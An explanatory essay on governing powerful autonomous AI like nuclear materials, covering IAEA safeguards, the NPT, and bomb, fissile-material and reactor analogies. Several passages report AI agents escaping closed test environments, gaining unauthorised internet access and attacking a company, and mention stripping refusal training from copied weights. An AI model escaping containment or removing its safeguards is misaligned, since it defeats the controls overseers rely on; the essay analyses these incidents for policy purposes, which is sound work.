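# Controlling powerful autonomous AI like nuclear materials, and the proposal for government AI monitors

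## How nuclear materials are controlled, and which AI systems are compared to them

Some technologists and strategists argue that governments should treat the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems much as they treat plutonium and enriched uranium, with few holders, armed guards, and inspectors who keep count. Some add that people alone could not monitor how the holders use such systems, and that only other AI could. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, combined these ideas in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, a 2024 interview with Nathan Gardels in the magazine *Noema*.

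Schmidt said that the more powerful systems, especially as they approach general intelligence, need "some limits on proliferation", meaning limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities, and that nobody had yet solved that problem. He suspected that the United States and China would each end up with a small number of extremely powerful computers capable of "autonomous invention", housed in an army base with its own nuclear power source and guarded by barbed wire and machine guns. Many weaker systems would stay widely available. He expected "AI checking AI" to be used to find out what new models can do, because the job is too hard for human monitors alone. A model cannot list everything it has learned, so testers have to ask for it piece by piece, and they cannot ask about a discovery they have not thought of.

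This was more a forecast than a plan. Schmidt named no threshold or inspectorate, and he thought treaties with China would be very difficult. He wanted both countries to accept one rule, that each tells the other when it begins training something completely new at the frontier, much as nuclear powers track and acknowledge each other's missile launches. He expected private companies to do the verification, at least in the West, because they can hire the right people, so a government-run monitor goes a step beyond what he described. Still, the site he described is close to a weapons depot, and judging the comparison requires knowing how states guard nuclear material.

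### Why the material matters

A nuclear explosive needs atoms that split when a neutron hits them and release more neutrons, so that the splitting multiplies within a tiny fraction of a second. Fissile material is material that can sustain this chain reaction. Bomb-makers have relied on two kinds, uranium-235 and plutonium.

Fissile material is much harder to get than the knowledge of how to make a bomb from it. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, describes in the magazine *Asterisk* (2023) how quickly that knowledge spread despite secrecy, and how countries of modest means, including Pakistan and North Korea, eventually built bombs. The limiting factor was fissile material and the plants that make it.

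Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in chains of centrifuges that separate the slightly lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to about 4%. At 20% uranium counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is around 90%. The same machines can enrich uranium for fuel or for bombs, so a state could secretly make highly enriched uranium in a civilian plant, or move reactor-grade uranium to a hidden plant and enrich it further there.

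Plutonium, by contrast, forms inside a reactor as the uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. It stays in the spent fuel, which is intensely radioactive, until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and chemically extracts the plutonium.

### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state must first declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It must also keep records of what each part of each plant received, produced, shipped and lost, and what remains. The state must give the agency the design of every plant, and for a new plant it must provide the first details once it has decided to build.

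Inspectors then test the books against the material. As the IAEA's *Safeguards Overview* describes the work, they audit the operator's records, compare them with the state's own reports, verify the inventory and take environmental samples. Most inspections are routine, some of them unannounced. Where a plant handles powder, liquid or gas there are no items to count, and the check comes down to a sum:

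*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Because of measurement error, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is almost never exactly zero, so the agency has to decide in advance what error rates it will accept. According to the IAEA *Safeguards Glossary* (2001), sampling plans for material accounting aim for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where the agency wants high assurance and a 20% chance where it accepts low assurance, and the statistical tests usually limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less.

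Between visits, seals and cameras monitor the material. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but it can't prevent them from doing so. An IAEA fact sheet from the pandemic years lists 25,600 seals, 1,414 surveillance cameras, 1,353 facilities and other locations under safeguards, and 2,975 field verifications. When inspectors plan their work, they assume that anyone who takes material will also hide the theft, for instance by falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another site during the inspection.

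The IAEA measures losses in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the agency cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. The 2022 edition of its glossary keeps the older values of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. How soon inspectors should detect a loss depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had everything else ready. The 2001 edition set the detection goals below for states where the agency had not yet ruled out undeclared material.

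| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxides and other compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

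By the figures in the top row, a well-prepared state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the weapon parts before inspectors were due to detect the diversion. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the quantities set for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are not technically defensible and should be cut to about one-eighth. That would put the plutonium figure at 1 kg.

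The IAEA at first treats a gap in a state's nuclear material accounts only as a discrepancy, and most gaps presumably have ordinary explanations. If the gap reaches one significant quantity, the agency treats it as a possible anomaly, in the same class as a tampered seal or a refusal to admit inspectors. The agency then asks the state for clarification and can take its concerns to the 35-country IAEA Board of Governors (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research [UNIDIR], 2020). The Board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The inspectors cannot punish anyone themselves, and the IAEA describes its system as an early warning mechanism and a trigger for responses by others.

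Coverage is also uneven, and it is lightest in the states that have nuclear weapons. In the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom), the agency inspects only selected facilities that the government has offered, and the government may withdraw material from them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In India, Israel and Pakistan, inspectors check only specified items.

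### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its record

That unevenness goes back to the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. States that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology for them. The others promised not to acquire weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards. In exchange, the nuclear-armed members agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline, and the treaty provided for cooperation on civilian nuclear technology.

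The result is impressive compared with what people expected at the time. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, had given him a secret study that named eight likely newcomers by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built weapons, and South Africa has since dismantled its six. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

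It is hard to say how much safeguards did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Robichaud describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its early years as "more signal than barrier", and France and China stayed outside it. Controls became much tighter after India's 1974 nuclear test, when supplier countries agreed on lists of equipment that they would export only under safeguards. The United States protected allies that gave up the bomb, and the Soviet Union restrained its own allies. Sanctions, Israeli air strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria, and a growing norm against acquiring nuclear weapons also helped. Overall, Robichaud argues that most governments considered the bomb and decided they did not want it, and that controls on material helped them keep to that decision by making the bomb slower and more expensive to get. If he is right, an AI scheme that copied only the accounting for nuclear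 material would leave out most of what limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

The main weakness of the inspections was that they concentrated on what a state had declared, which allowed Iraq to run a covert weapons programme while it was subject to safeguards. UN teams dismantled the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's member states concluded that inspectors must check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1997 they adopted a model Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site, generally with a day's notice and sometimes with two hours', and take samples beyond the declared locations. States accept the protocol voluntarily, and about 140 have it in force.

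The NPT allows members to withdraw on three months' notice. In the early 1990s, the IAEA discovered that North Korea, then a member, had secretly extracted plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

The treaty still has about 190 parties, but their last three Review Conferences have ended without an agreed document. The most recent, in May 2026, failed largely because the United States and Iran could not agree on wording about Iran, as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The next conference is due in 2031.

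Iran is also the current test of the inspection system. The IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon followed. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. Since the attacks, Iran has not accounted for this uranium or let inspectors back into the bombed sites. In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China hold vetoes and action is unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

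Two months later Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Board that without information and access the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Mehr News Agency's *غروسي يتخذ موقفًا ضد إيران من جديد* also quotes him as saying that the agency had lost track of the uranium at the damaged sites for some 18 months. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study leaving the NPT. Iran remains a member and says that it does not seek nuclear weapons. The accounting worked in that it shows roughly how much uranium is missing, but nobody outside Iran can say where all of it is.

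### Which AI systems are meant

The counterpart of fissile material in AI is less obvious, and seeing why takes a little of the machinery.

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Programmers don't choose these weights. In training, a computer feeds the model an enormous body of text, compares the model's guess at each next word with the real one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that pass a test. All this takes a vast amount of processing power, called compute, which developers get from thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Weaker chips can do the same work if there are enough of them, which is why Schmidt described American limits on chip exports to China as a tax on cost that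 slows progress without ruling it out.

Training an AI model produces a file of weights. A state, company or person that has this file and enough chips to run the model is a holder of the system. Running one copy takes far less compute than training did. Someone who types questions into a company's website is only a user and has no access to the weights. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the file, so anyone with enough chips can become a holder. Schmidt worried more about these models than about the big Western companies, which he expected governments to regulate tightly in the end. He said published weights spread around the world at once, including to Russia, Iran and North Korea.

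A model on its own only produces output such as text. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools such as a browser or a command line and run it in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. An agent is more autonomous the longer the loop runs and the more the agent decides before a person looks. Schmidt's example was an agent that reads all of chemistry, forms hypotheses, tests them in a laboratory and adds the results to its knowledge. He expected millions of agents to work together, and he set the limit at the point where they communicate in ways that people cannot follow.

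The comparison with nuclear material applies to powerful autonomous AI systems, meaning models that can use tools their operators give them to pursue long tasks without step-by-step direction, and that could cause large-scale harm. The dangers Schmidt listed were biological weapons, cyberattacks and, further off, a model that keeps improving itself without human help. The comparison does not cover most everyday AI, such as spam filters, machine translation, film recommendations and software that sorts photographs.

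The comparison also excludes many harmful kinds of AI. Schmidt mentioned face recognition, which China has used against the Uyghurs, and deepfakes, a problem he thought largely unsolvable because anyone can make them for almost nothing. Neither needs a rare system that a government could lock up. Chat assistants are harder to classify. An assistant that drafts letters is an everyday product, but it may run on the same weights as an agent that works unsupervised for hours. In that case the comparison applies to the weights and whoever holds them, not to the person asking for a letter.

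There is no agreed line between the two groups. Nuclear materials do have thresholds, 20% enrichment for uranium and 8 kg for plutonium, though the 8 kg figure is contested. In 2023, OpenAI's founders suggested that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Robichaud objected that the IAEA can do its job because people broadly agree on which nuclear activities are dangerous and how to monitor them, and he saw no such agreement about AI. He thought compute was the most likely target for controls, since large clusters of chips are expensive and inspectors could locate them, but he conceded that it is hard to tell from the chips whether people are using them for good or harmful purposes.

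## How far dangerous AI resembles nuclear weapons

People who compare AI with nuclear technology may mean the bomb, the fissile material inside it, or the power reactor, and they often switch between them. For example, an interviewer once asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bomb. Hassabis answered that the world needs an international institution to govern AI, and gave the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, as an example. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) opens with this exchange and urges policymakers to drop nuclear models altogether. But the three comparisons lead to different policies, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

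### Bomb, material and reactor

Comparing AI to a bomb treats it as a finished weapon that is dangerous because somebody might use it. This leads to policies about who may order its use, how to deter an enemy, and how many weapons each side may keep. The comparison can also be used to argue for developing AI faster. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, modeled on the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the current race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026) quotes both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

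If AI is like fissile material, the scarce ingredient in nuclear weapons, governments would count it, guard it and restrict its export. Proposals to limit how many parties hold powerful AI rely on this comparison.

If AI is like a nuclear reactor, it is useful but may have an accident. A government would license operators, require evidence of safety before start-up, send inspectors, and make operators pay for damage. It would have no particular reason to limit the number of operators who met the standard. *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, takes this view. Public backlash after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed the nuclear industry, and a single large AI disaster could undermine public trust in the same way.

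The best-known public statements fall under different headings. A 2026 essay in the journal *Foreign Affairs* collects several of them, and *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, an article from the Romanian news channel Digi24, recounts the essay at length. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, has called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. This is a comparison to the bomb, although it only ranks the danger and implies no particular control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described the most powerful models as nuclear material that people could turn into weapons, a clear comparison to fissile material. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often refers to the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. His remarks fit fissile material best, because the agency's inspectors count material, but they partly fit the reactor, because the IAEA also promotes safe use and sets standards.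 John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has drawn a nuclear comparison as well, but Digi24 does not quote it, and it could belong under any of the three headings.

Scholars' views have varied as much as the executives'. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for articles, preprints and policy reports in English, then checked the reference lists of what she found for more. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, that made no recommendations, or that proposed only extending existing treaties or laws to particular military uses of AI.

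She sorted the 43 into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to govern it
- security risks and strategy between states
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

The works on early history and strategy generally compare AI to a bomb, those on institutions use the IAEA as a model and so compare AI to fissile material, and those on domestic regulation compare it to reactors. This grouping is loose, since proposals to restrict chips, for instance, appear in the works on strategy as well as those on institutions.

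### The argument from likeness

Advocates of nuclear-style control usually point to four similarities between AI and nuclear technology: both could do catastrophic harm, both have civil and military uses, rival states have competed for both, and scientists who knew them well warned about them early. Governments put nuclear technology under exceptional controls, so these advocates conclude that governments should do the same with AI.

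Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that strict control of AI would be worth having, not that nuclear methods would work. Those methods rely on the fact that a bomb needs a material very few can make, which is not among the premises.

The case for controlling AI like nuclear materials depends mostly on its premise about harm, which is also its least settled. In May 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, objects that people who equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack risk repeating the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The critics in AI Frontiers wrote in June 2025 that it was still uncertain whether AI would give unskilled people the knowledge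 to make weapons of mass destruction. They added that AI is only one of several things that make such weapons easier for a country to get. Having more physics PhDs is another, but nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

The point about uncertainty was fair at the time, but the comparison with PhDs is weak. A physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help, whereas someone with a capable model can start another copy whenever chips are available, and may be able to remove any training that makes it refuse.

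The easiest premise to grant is that AI, like nuclear technology, has both civil and military uses. If anything, this is truer of AI. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as AI Frontiers notes, whereas most uses of AI are likely to be commercial, or military uses other than weapons. Strict control of AI would therefore restrict far more harmless activity, and it would be harder to decide what to restrict. Hickey (2024), one of the works that Hatz reviews, draws a lesson from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. It argues that inspectors will be able to verify an AI agreement only if engineers first find ways to make permitted systems technically distinguishable from restricted ones.

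States also compete over AI, but scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for this competition as a whole because AI is a general technology, not a weapon. They keep the phrase for military applications. Kluth, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, uses two games in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* to explain why the distinction matters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does, yet both would prefer that neither cheated. Rivals who play repeatedly can settle into stability, since each can answer a betrayal in the next round. Kluth sees Cold War deterrence in these terms, but he thinks the AI race is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, whoever swerves loses, and both crash if neither swerves. In Chicken, a miscalculation can be enough to cause the crash.

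A formal model in Hatz's review suggests something similar. Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with features of a patent race, where being first is an advantage. They found that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. They also found something that nuclear history alone would not have suggested, which is that investment in safety can increase the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

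The premise about early warnings adds less than it seems to, because a warning from people who understand a technology is evidence that the technology is dangerous, and so supports the premise about harm more than it adds a separate similarity. Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the bomb and tried to get his colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret. Szilard's record is mixed. Grace (2015), also in Hatz's review, judges that the secrecy campaign had limited or ambiguous success. Szilard also wrote the August 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany could be building them. The letter helped to start the American bomb programme, and Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret.

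### Why AI is a poor match for the bomb

The comparison with nuclear weapons has the most problems. Getting even one crude nuclear weapon immediately changes a country's position in the world. AI Frontiers calls this a binary value, since a state either has the bomb or does not. The value of AI, like that of aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity, depends on how good it is and how much of it a country has. A slightly worse model is slightly less useful, and there is no obvious moment at which a country "gets" AI and others must react.

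The critics concede that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, which would make the value of AI binary after all. They set this possibility aside because the concept is ambiguous and unproven. But many people who use the bomb comparison have that possibility in mind. Experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence with the birth of nuclear weapons, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The objection therefore holds for today's AI but doesn't rule out the comparison for superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. A policy that rests on superintelligence needs a separate argument that the advantage would last, because the nuclear comparison can't provide one.

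The comparison also fails because the decision-makers and their decisions differ. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons compares this to the power of a few chief executives to release models that could eventually contribute to harm for millions of people, and she thinks the comparison is useful insofar as it makes people uneasy about that power. But a president has won an election and faces some checks, while the executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. Congress can impeach a president, the cabinet can invoke the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an order that breaks the laws of armed conflict.

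Releasing an AI model also differs from launching a nuclear weapon, which could kill multitudes within half an hour. Any harm from a release comes later and through other people's choices. In a line that Gibbons quotes, the *Foreign Affairs* essay says nuclear weapons have no counterpart to publicly releasing a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". ChatGPT's maker wanted it to spread quickly, and it gained a million users within days and 100 million within months (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*).

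The US Department of Defense uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, so that nobody can steal one or launch one by accident. In the same War on the Rocks article, Gibbons contrasts this with the AI industry, whose business model relies on rapid, wide distribution. She grants that companies have taken modest steps, such as when Anthropic initially shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted users, who could patch weaknesses in their software. She still thinks surety looks much harder for AI than for warheads, citing the OpenAI agents that escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. If models are as dangerous as some experts claim, she writes, they should have the same level of surety as nuclear weapons, but she doubts that this is possible.

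According to Digi24, the *Foreign Affairs* essay attributes part of the 81 years without nuclear war to luck and cites the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as one of the moments when the world came close to catastrophe. Managing AI rivalry by deterrence would therefore mean copying a system that nearly failed, with only one history to judge it by.

The bomb comparison holds only for rules about how AI is used. Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a partisan opinion piece by a former American nuclear war planner, proposes that a named person must remain accountable for the most dangerous systems, that two people must approve irreversible actions, and that no AI may authorise a strategic attack on its own. The objections above do not apply to these rules, since none of them depends on AI being scarce or on its value being all-or-nothing,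 but they do depend on the holder of the AI wanting to obey them.

### Why AI is not much like plutonium

Critics in AI Frontiers describe the nonproliferation system as an export cartel whose members sell nuclear material for energy but refuse it to states that want weapons. Such a cartel works only if its members control something others can't get without them, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. The critics argue that AI has no equivalent, because people can copy technical knowledge and trained models indefinitely. They accept that a handful of companies dominate advanced chipmaking, but they point to smuggling into China and expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually.

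This is the strongest objection to the material comparison, and copying makes it stronger than the cartel argument suggests. If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, the inspectors' accounts come out about 8 kg short, but a thief who copies a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A government can still guard weights that exist in only a few places, as it would at Schmidt's fortified sites, but not those of an open-weight model, which are already public.

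Some scholars accept all this and move the comparison from weights to chips, which are physical objects and come from few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whom Hatz cites as the main example, acknowledge that the comparison with uranium has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones would be harder for inspectors to detect, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. They borrow only the principle of controlling whichever input is hardest to replace.

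The cartel argument is less decisive against this narrower version. The critics treat control over an input as something a government either has or lacks, which fits poorly with their own point that the value of AI comes by degrees. If a country gains from being somewhat ahead, it also gains from controls that hold rivals back for a while. The critics concede that export controls provide some time. Their objection rules out permanent control of the technology, but it doesn't settle whether a delay would be worthwhile.

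Private ownership creates a different problem. States designed and built nuclear weapons and still mostly control them, whereas most advanced AI is built by companies that have strong commercial motives and move faster than governments can regulate them. A treaty modeled on the NPT would bind governments, so a government would need real control over its own companies before it could promise anything on their behalf. The nuclear powers of 1968 could largely skip that step, though the need for it does not make an AI treaty impossible.

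There has been no AI disaster that everyone recognises as one. Several works in Hatz's review cite the shock of Hiroshima as one reason states agreed on nuclear dangers, and like Robichaud they see no such agreement about AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that advanced models got out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. These recent incidents worried officials in Washington but have caused no large-scale damage. The *Foreign Affairs* essay describes them as remote from most people's lives and infers that they are unlikely to create the lasting political pressure that an oversight system needs.

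History supports this objection less than it seems to. Hiroshima did not produce nonproliferation by itself. An American plan for international ownership of the dangerous parts of nuclear technology failed within a few years of the bombing, and the NPT came only in 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. On that account, agreement on AI depends on the United States and China reaching a common view of what restraint would bring them, which a disaster might or might not hasten.

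The *Foreign Affairs* essay shares Robichaud's doubt that control over material was the main limit on the spread of nuclear weapons, and it adds examples. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, which came with security guarantees and access to markets. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies and turned to regional cooperation. States determined enough to withstand the pressure, such as India and Israel, built the bomb. It is hard to imagine governments deciding that they do not want advanced AI, because it promises gains across their whole economies. The generality of AI therefore weakens the comparison with nuclear materials more than the ease of copying it does, since even a perfect system of accounting would face nearly universal demand.

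### How well the reactor comparison holds up

Most of these objections don't apply to the comparison with nuclear reactors. Private companies run reactors in many countries, so private ownership is no obstacle. A safety regulator can work even if the technology isn't scarce and its strategic value isn't binary, and it can start without a treaty. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, nuclear policy specialists LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons, and should come first.

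The works that Hatz groups under domestic regulation are fairly specific about what to borrow. Wasil and colleagues (2024) want "affirmative safety", a central principle of nuclear regulation, under which a developer must demonstrate that certain risks stay below preset limits. The regulator can then act without first having to show that a system is dangerous. Several other works call for a single external oversight body with its own technical expertise, which would monitor systems through development, testing and deployment. Stein and colleagues (2024) would let private auditors check a company's governance and security under public supervision, with public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests of the models. Trout (2024) looks to nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident, caps the sum it must pay, and requires insurance or a government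 guarantee. Ortega (2025) recommends that developers decide in advance which kinds of event they must report.

The AI Frontiers article comes close to this position, although it rejects "nuclear-style approaches". It recommends models such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines may go on sale, and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Medicines and aviation are also among the industries that the Hatz paper studies, alongside nuclear power, in its discussion of safety regulation. The AI Frontiers article mainly opposes attempts to keep AI scarce. Its case against reactor-style regulation is little more than the complaint that the word "nuclear" directs attention to weapons.

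The reactor comparison also has problems. "Affirmative safety" assumes that a developer can estimate the risk. Engineers can say a good deal about how a reactor behaves when a pump fails, because they designed the parts and understand the physics. A model's developer often cannot explain why the weights produce a particular output, and several works in the review cite this opacity as a challenge that nuclear regulators do not face. Liability also requires an operator to sue, but once a company has published the weights, thousands of strangers may be running altered copies, some in countries where the regulator has no power.

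None of the three comparisons captures autonomy. Plutonium and warheads do not try to get around the measures that secure them. The reactor is the closest comparison, since its builders plan for a process that can run out of control and put a containment building around it. But a reactor does not search its containment for gaps, while the models in the recent incidents got past barriers that their developers had set up. A safety case for a powerful autonomous AI system would have to cover what the system might do to its own safety measures, and nuclear engineering offers little guidance on that.

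### What a weak likeness can still teach

Hatz's main finding is that many of the 43 works use the nuclear comparison for purposes other than copying a policy, so the resemblance between AI and nuclear technology does not need to be close. Some take concepts from nuclear strategy. Deterrence theory gave writers a vocabulary for asking whether rival AI powers could hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and for describing where the two situations differ. Others use nuclear history to identify mistakes to avoid. Ord (2022) notes that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and infers that AI developers should not put off safety work in the belief that secrecy will give them a comfortable lead at the end. Differences can be as useful as similarities for this purpose, since people can learn from finding out why an IAEA for AI would struggle.

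The comparison has also led people to take bold proposals more seriously. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people proposed that nations hand all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue that such ideas would have seemed naive in ordinary times. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revive the idea for AI. The precedent does not make their proposal more workable, especially since the 1946 original failed, but it does counter the objection that no government would ever discuss such a thing.

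Hatz makes a good case that critics often attack a use of the analogy that scholars are not making, but her method favours that conclusion. She included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so nearly all of the 43 come from people who already found the comparison worthwhile. She also repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that nuclear history is a sample of one. The borrowed terms "arms race" and "Manhattan Project" imply that somebody must win, which is a large part of what Gibbons and the Stanford critics object to. Politicians, who do want policies to copy, hear those terms far more often than they read scholars' more careful uses of the analogy.

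## Why some people want few such systems to exist

One argument for keeping powerful autonomous AI systems scarce is that the more parties are able to cause a catastrophe, the more likely it is that one of them will. This argument doesn't depend on the systems resembling plutonium. But "few systems" could mean several things, and limiting one may not limit the others.

### What to count

A government could count any of the following:

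- developers, meaning organisations that can train such a model
- distinct models, meaning separate sets of weights
- holders, who have the weights and can run them
- running copies, meaning agents at work at a given moment

Suppose one company trains one model and runs it as a million agents in its own data centres. That makes one developer, one model, one holder and a million copies. A legal limit of three developers, three models or three holders would not affect this company, but a limit of a thousand copies would stop nearly all its work. Now suppose the company publishes the weights, and 10,000 people with enough chips download them. There is still one developer but now 10,001 holders, and the number of distinct models grows as people retrain the model for their own purposes.

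Nuclear specialists face a milder version of this problem. They call it horizontal proliferation when more states get the bomb, and vertical proliferation when states that already have it build more. Robichaud notes in Asterisk that efforts to limit vertical proliferation were less successful than efforts to limit horizontal proliferation. Few states have the bomb, but when the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union were still targeting each other with 57,000 weapons.

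Past a certain point, more nuclear warheads may not matter much. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the United States, with ten thousand warheads to the Soviet Union's six thousand, was no better or worse off than when its lead was larger, because neither side could destroy enough of the other's weapons to escape retaliation. More copies of an AI system, however, probably keep adding capability. A second million agents can search more software for weaknesses or do more research, and anyone who has the system and spare chips can start them in minutes.

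Whether to count holders, developers or copies of these systems depends on the danger. Deliberate misuse requires someone who controls a system and wants to do harm, so the natural measure is the number of holders. The risk that competition makes people careless depends on the number of developers. A model's copies share any hidden flaw, so the number of copies affects how fast and how widely the harm spreads. Most arguments for scarcity are about holders, though their advocates don't always say so.

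### The argument and its arithmetic

Schmidt returned to the subject a year after his *Noema* interview. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that all nations have an interest in keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors, because capable AI hackers and virologists would make catastrophes easier to cause. They also argue that a state which lost control of its own AI would endanger every other state. Their case is one version of a more general argument:

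- Each additional holder adds some chance of misuse or an accident.
- A single failure could be very large, and impossible to reverse.
- Defenders cannot always prevent or repair the harm.
- Therefore, other things being equal, fewer holders means less risk.

The claims about severity and repair matter as much as the claim about numbers. Each additional driver adds some chance of a fatal crash, but nobody proposes allowing only a few drivers in the world, because one crash kills few people and the rest of society carries on. By contrast, an engineered disease could keep spreading after its maker had died or changed his mind.

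If each of *n* holders has the same yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

The term in brackets is one holder's chance of getting through the year safely. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* holders do. The table below uses a risk of 1% per holder per year as an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure.

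| Holders | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 26% |
| 9 | 9% | 60% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |

Cutting the number of holders from 50 to three greatly reduces the combined risk, but three holders at this level of risk are still not safe for long. Under the same formula, the choice of holders can matter more than their number. Fifty careful holders with a yearly risk of 0.05% each have a combined yearly risk of about 2.5%, compared with about 27% for three reckless holders at 10% each. A limit on numbers therefore helps most when the holders it excludes would have been at least as dangerous as the ones it admits.

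### When every copy has the same flaw

Independence is a reasonable assumption for fifty unconnected criminals, but a poor one for fifty companies that run the same model, and a worse one for a million copies of that model in one company's data centres.

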